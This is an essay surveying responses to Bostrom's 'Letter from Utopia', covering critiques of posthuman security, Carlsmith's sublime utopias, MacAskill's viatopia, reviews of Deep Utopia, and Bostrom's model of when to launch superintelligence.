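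Porter himself argues that some values conflict by their nature, so nobody can maximise them all at once. His example is beauty and equality. If being beautiful means standing out, people can't all be equally beautiful. He illustrates this with Ted Chiang's story "Liking What You See", in which a technology makes people unable to see beauty in faces. It works well at a school where many pupils have facial abnormalities, because the other children no longer shun them, but everyone who uses it gives up enjoying beautiful faces.

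Most of the goods in the letter are not like this, since one person's good health or clear memory doesn't make anyone else's worse. But at least two of the letter's values may conflict. The sender wants the risk of death to keep falling, and also describes society in Utopia as a mesh "for life and adventure". If adventure requires real danger, then the safer posthumans become, the less of it they can have. Perhaps it requires only an uncertain outcome, as in chess. If not, posthumans will have to balance safety against adventure, as humans do now. Their lives could still be much better than ours, even if they couldn't have both in full.

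### A life with less to lose

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), worry more about what would happen if posthumans were so secure than about whether they could be. Both are professors of English. Their book criticizes research on existential risk, and its conclusion is titled "Opening the 'Letter from Utopia'". In the third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they complain that nobody in the field asks what "existential" means. In the tradition of Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Beauvoir, to exist is to be mortal, exposed and without guarantees, and to have to make sense of a limited life. Our capacity to care about ourselves, other people and the world is closely connected to this condition. Schuster and Woods say that Bostrom's posthuman apparently enjoys everything such a being can enjoy "without being burdened by the existential condition itself".

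Some critics think this is self-defeating. They quote the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who held that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite and that the idea of an infinite being contradicts itself. A contributor to the medievalists' blog had a similar worry in 2007, asking in *Letter from Utopia* whether someone who lived forever would still be human.

The letter's posthumans are still finite, however, because they have only postponed death. Schuster and Woods could reply that a death billions of years away would hardly make anyone anxious. But even if care depends on vulnerability, it doesn't follow that we should stay vulnerable. Nurses care for people because they are ill, but nobody thinks we should keep people ill so that nurses can care for them.

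Schuster and Woods discuss a different reply, by the philosopher Ray Brassier, who wants to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of a more just world. He asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as givens. They answer that such powerful technologies might escape collective control and leave humanity with changes it could never undo.

This seems a better argument than the one about care. Schuster and Woods develop it using the work of Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's who wrote about ethics in an age of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Jonas held that we must leave later generations a habitable world and the capacity to be responsible for it, but that we have no duty to achieve utopia or immortality, or to end all suffering. If he is right, the letter's "upside imperative" is at most an invitation. Schuster and Woods also take his argument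 to rule out making permanent decisions of this kind for future generations. A transhumanist could object that staying human is also a decision made for them. It is, but our descendants could reverse it by becoming posthuman later, whereas posthumans might find it impossible to go back. This difference is a good reason to move slowly and prefer reversible steps, but a weak reason never to start.

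Schuster and Woods share Miah's concern about inequality. Bostrom says that transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available and want individuals to have broad discretion over how to use it. Schuster and Woods reply that "widely available" does not mean free or universal, and that no new technology has ever been equally accessible to everyone. In *A better way of being?*, Van Beers (2022) raises a related doubt about whether transhumanists can rely on human rights. Transhumanists argue that human rights permit and even require enhancement. The letter contains a trace of this argument, since its sender calls pleasure "the birthright of every creature". Van Beers thinks transhumanism and human rights are only superficially compatible. In her view, even a transhumanist who starts from human rights will probably help to bring about a world that is hardly utopian by humanist standards. Whether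 she is right would depend partly on how posthumans would treat people who chose to stay human, which the letter never discusses.

The phrase "every creature" also raises Miah's question to the sender about what happened to the animals. In the 2020 text, the sender hopes that all creatures will one day greet the rising sun with joy. Schuster and Woods ask whether utopia can ever be compulsory. Animals cannot consent to having their minds and bodies redesigned, so utopia would have to be compulsory for most of the creatures the sender hopes to help.

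## How the letter is used to describe a good future with advanced AI

The sender of the *Letter from Utopia* expects humans to carry out the three transformations themselves, with their best science, technology and politics. AI could change who does that work. In his 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom writes that superintelligent systems could devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful vigour, and he mentions moving minds into computers as a more radical possibility. This is roughly the letter's first transformation. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, that people could in principle gain most of the same abilities without advanced AI, but that realistically, if we do get there, it will be through AI.

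If he is right, the letter can show what success with AI might bring, and so what people would lose if AI killed them or took permanent control. Few other texts offer such a picture. In the same interview, Bostrom says that most people can list several dystopias but would struggle to name one utopia.

Calum Chace, who writes about AI, cited the letter in a blog post in early 2016 as evidence that Bostrom is no doom-sayer. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken about both the promise and the peril of AI, prompted, according to Chace, by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the media had heard only the peril. The letter is good evidence that Bostrom had great hopes for the future years before he became famous for warning about AI. But it contains no estimate of how likely those hopes are to come true, and someone can believe that a wonderful future is possible while expecting a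 disaster. Bostrom's hopes and warnings also appear together in *Letter from Utopia: Talking to Nick Bostrom*, an interview that takes its title from the letter and is mostly about *Superintelligence*.

Daniel Speyer excerpted the letter for Secular Solstice, a non-religious midwinter gathering with songs and speeches. He introduces Bostrom as the source of an image the audience has already met, a "Disneyland with no Children", which in *Superintelligence* is a technologically magnificent society with nobody in it to enjoy it. Speyer keeps the letter's moment of bliss, the soot, the closing door and, although the event is secular, the prayer that felt heard. He drops the three transformations and the plea for help, so listeners hear only that they should hold on to the memory of how good life can be, which is probably the part of the letter that most people can accept.

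### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has also written about whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, makes the most careful use of the letter in "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia" (2021). He takes the word "Utopia" from Bostrom and applies it to any profoundly good future. He thinks people underestimate such a future because they imagine the present world with its worst problems fixed. He thinks the gap between that repaired world and the best possible one is more like the gap between being asleep and being awake than the gap between a mediocre job and a beach holiday.

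Carlsmith calls a utopia *concrete* if people picture it in specific, human-scale detail. One of his friends, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. George Orwell complained that all efforts to describe permanent happiness had failed, but Carlsmith thinks our failure to imagine a perfect society is little evidence about how good a society could be. He worries more that concrete utopias are too small. He quotes Bostrom's joke about great apes who consider whether to evolve into humans and list having a lot of bananas as an advantage, which is correct but leaves out almost everything else they would gain.

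A *sublime* utopia is one that people describe as beyond their current understanding. This avoids the banana mistake, but it can leave the description with no content. Carlsmith compares a heaven where angels sing hymns and you are with your family again to one where you are eternally united with God in a perfect love that no finite mind can comprehend. The second is less parochial but much harder to get excited about.

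Carlsmith calls the letter the best depiction of a sublime utopia he has encountered, and recommends the 2008 text because the 2020 revision lost some of his favourite parts. He particularly admires a method he finds in it, which he describes as extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments. We start from a moment when we realised life could be far better than we had thought. We notice what changed in that moment, perhaps that we were more awake or more loving, and suppose that the same change continues well beyond where any human has stopped. We can't picture the end, but we know the direction, and that gives the description some content. He thinks the method also works for relationships, communities and ways of finding out what is true, which is a useful extension because the letter is almost entirely about individual experience.

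The 2008 text calls a reader's memory of such a moment "fading proof". Carlsmith agrees that we basically have proof that life can be as good as the best experience anyone has had. He is nearly as confident that even the best experiences so far are nowhere near the limit. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, none of which is close to what physics allows. Small changes in its chemistry already make a dramatic difference to how life feels, and the differences in brain structure and size between ants, mice, monkeys and humans are small compared with what is possible.

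This goes further than the letter, whose only reason to expect something beyond human experience is the analogy with music. But it mainly concerns what brains could do, and we also need to know whether people would care. Carlsmith recognises this, and his best guess at how he could be wrong is that human values are small, so that people don't or can't value things very different in depth and intensity from what they have now. Some human values do look like this. A person who wants to bring up her children well and be useful to her neighbours may find nothing missing from an ordinary good life. Curiosity and the love of beauty have no such obvious limit, so the letter may be right about some of what we value and wrong about the rest.

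Carlsmith hardly mentions AI, but he points out that the idea of a vast space of possible minds also underlies many worries about it. On this view, the difference between an advanced AI and a human is more like that between a human and an ant than that between a genius and a fool. The letter's hope rests on the same idea but also requires its sender to have experiences worth having, whereas an AI can be dangerous merely by being very capable.

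### Religion and the danger of believing in paradise

People sometimes dismiss hopes like these as the "rapture of the nerds". Carlsmith replies that his argument needs no unusual metaphysics and doesn't assume that the technology is coming soon. It requires only that peak experiences are changes in brains and bodies that could go much further, whether or not they reveal any hidden truth. Unlike heaven, his Utopia would be a physical place with frictions, disputes over resources and limits on what anyone could do, and it would not last for ever. He is still happy for people to feel hope, wonder and humility towards it.

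This does not answer Hauskeller's charge of wish-fulfilment, since a future can be entirely physical and still appeal to us because it fulfils old wishes.

Carlsmith takes the political danger more seriously. He quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that when people begin to make the dream of paradise real, others get in the way, and the rulers build "a little gulag on the side of Eden". Carlsmith concludes that we shouldn't spend much time now working out what Utopia looks like. He thinks we should protect the possibility of Utopia and leave the details to a much wiser and safer species. He still wants us to keep a rough picture of it in mind, since how good the future could be may affect our decisions. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise people wise enough to take over the job, and people in a hurry to build paradise will probably believe they are wise enough.

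### How much a good future could miss

William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on how to improve the long-term future, puts numbers on a similar idea in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse. He doubts that it is enough for humanity to survive. He says that people asked to describe utopia might describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what we currently want. The step from today's world to that "common-sense utopia" might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future we could feasibly achieve.

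He illustrates this with figures close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all the future's value, and that if it does, the future would on average be worth 10% of the best feasible one.

| | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
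| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Surviving future made perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be worth 10% of the best possible one, making that future as good as possible would gain 36 times as much as ensuring survival. Raising its value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

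The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the surviving future were worth 90% of the best, making survival certain would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. In general, perfecting the future offers the larger gain only if the chance of survival is higher than the surviving future's share of the best possible value. Carlsmith's worry matters here too. If human values are small, a repaired version of our world might already be close to the best future by our standards, and survival would be most of what was left to secure.

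The figures also assume complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, since it may be much harder to improve the future if humanity survives than to make survival more likely. He therefore says only that the two kinds of work are of roughly comparable priority.

Although MacAskill thinks so much is at stake, he believes it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He proposes that we aim for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. The letter's sender also has "no blueprint", but does specify more pleasure, larger minds and much longer lives. Someone who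 followed MacAskill's advice would treat even these as proposals for a wiser society to examine. The letter uses moths that burn on their way to the light to illustrate the danger of never reaching utopia. MacAskill would add the danger that a society could reach a wonderful state, settle there and never discover how much more it could have had.

### Nothing left to do

The sender never explains what people in Utopia need to do all day. Bostrom (2024) takes up this question in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and then enter a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He asks what would give life meaning then.

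In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do nearly all paid work, but people can still fill their lives with hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In *deep redundancy*, these activities also begin to lose their point. For example, tiny robots could exercise our bodies while we sleep, and brain editing could give us skills without study. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis mentions the hardest case, parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who insisted on doing it themselves would always be doing some harm.

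Readers of the letter, by contrast, have a very strong purpose, because the senders cannot exist without their help. If the readers succeed, their descendants may never be needed as much as they are.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom gives two main answers. The first is that other goods might make up for any loss of purpose. People could have immense pleasure and "heartrending beauty", and AI could design challenges for them, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. The letter's sender would recognise this answer. The second answer is about meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good around us isn't enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but complains that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh lost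 meaning against added pleasure, so we can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

Some people will want a purpose that nobody has invented for them. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that Bostrom suggests ritual and duties to the dead for these people. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, for example, a robot can't do it for you. The letter contains a trace of this idea when its sender says that imperfection in Utopia is "how we honor the traditions and wishes of the past".

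Alexander doubts that the solutions go far enough, since sport might lose its excitement if a computer could predict every weightlifter's results from their genes and training. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia doesn't operate and climbers can die. Such zones would make the letter's Utopia somewhat less safe but give it some of the adventure it promises. Alexander still wonders what rescuers should do if a dying climber has second thoughts.

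Davis also complains that Bostrom never sets a story in utopia, which would test whether outsiders could recognise its inhabitants' lives as happy and meaningful. The letter comes closest to such a story, but it has almost no events, so it doesn't pass this test. He also objects that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare in a solved world, although humans who lived to see it would surely want to change. The letter is bolder in this respect, because its sender has already changed.

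Bostrom also returns to the letter's hope for "all the creatures". Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which advanced aliens arrive on Earth and decide they must preserve its ecosystem in its natural splendour, including predators such as psychopaths. Bostrom is mocking humans who want to preserve nature as it is, however much its animals suffer.

It is less clear whether the book mentions the letter. Neither Bostrom's description of the book nor Hammerton's review mentions it. When summarising what Bostrom says about bliss, Alexander quotes the letter's line about tears of gratitude that would make rivers overflow, but he doesn't give a source. Bostrom may well have reused the line in the book, but Alexander could also have taken it from the letter.

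The two works have different aims. Bostrom told Greenberg that *Deep Utopia* "isn't trying to sell Utopia", which is what the letter's sender is trying to do. He also said that life in a solved world might require us to give up some of our values or rethink them fundamentally. The sender calls Utopia the kind of life "that yours should have been" and doesn't mention this possibility. Bostrom also gave a reason to be careful about approaching Utopia one step at a time. He said the present world would simply be better without childhood leukaemia, but if we keep adding improvements, we may reach a world that no longer attracts us, as can happen with too much plastic surgery.

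### Early death and delay

Bostrom doesn't cite the letter in his 2026 paper, but he deals with two of its sender's complaints, that people die too soon and that Utopia could have come sooner. He thinks developing superintelligence is like having a risky operation for severe heart disease, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Some 170,000 people die every day, so holding off on superintelligence isn't safe either. The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, since a patient accepts the risk for herself, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk. Bostrom does acknowledge that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

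In the simplest version of his timing model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the added safety outweighs the deaths. If that share is 10%, the best time to launch under his formula is when the chance that the launch kills everyone has fallen to about 19%. A 50% risk would take a little over nine years to fall that far.

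In this model, the sender's rapturous description of Utopia barely strengthens the case for hurrying. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better than life now, the acceptable risk would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people killed in a catastrophe would miss Utopia just as they would if they died of old age. The effect is larger for people who care less about later years, but Bostrom finds that it soon levels off for them too.

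He also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. The letter's sender thinks that is not enough even "to get started in a serious way". Bostrom agrees with the sender, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remedy. If he is wrong, people have less to gain from launching superintelligence early and the young have more to lose, so the best delay would be considerably longer.

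Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until advanced AI exists and then be ready to pause, often for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most about its safety by studying the real system. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. One critic expected people to quote the analysis as a vague case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse the paper's person-affecting view.

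The letter's advice to aim the "biggest gun" at ageing fits this model well. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it. Fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at present death rates. So anyone who wants to reach Utopia alive, but fears what AI might do on the way, has a good reason to work on ageing first.
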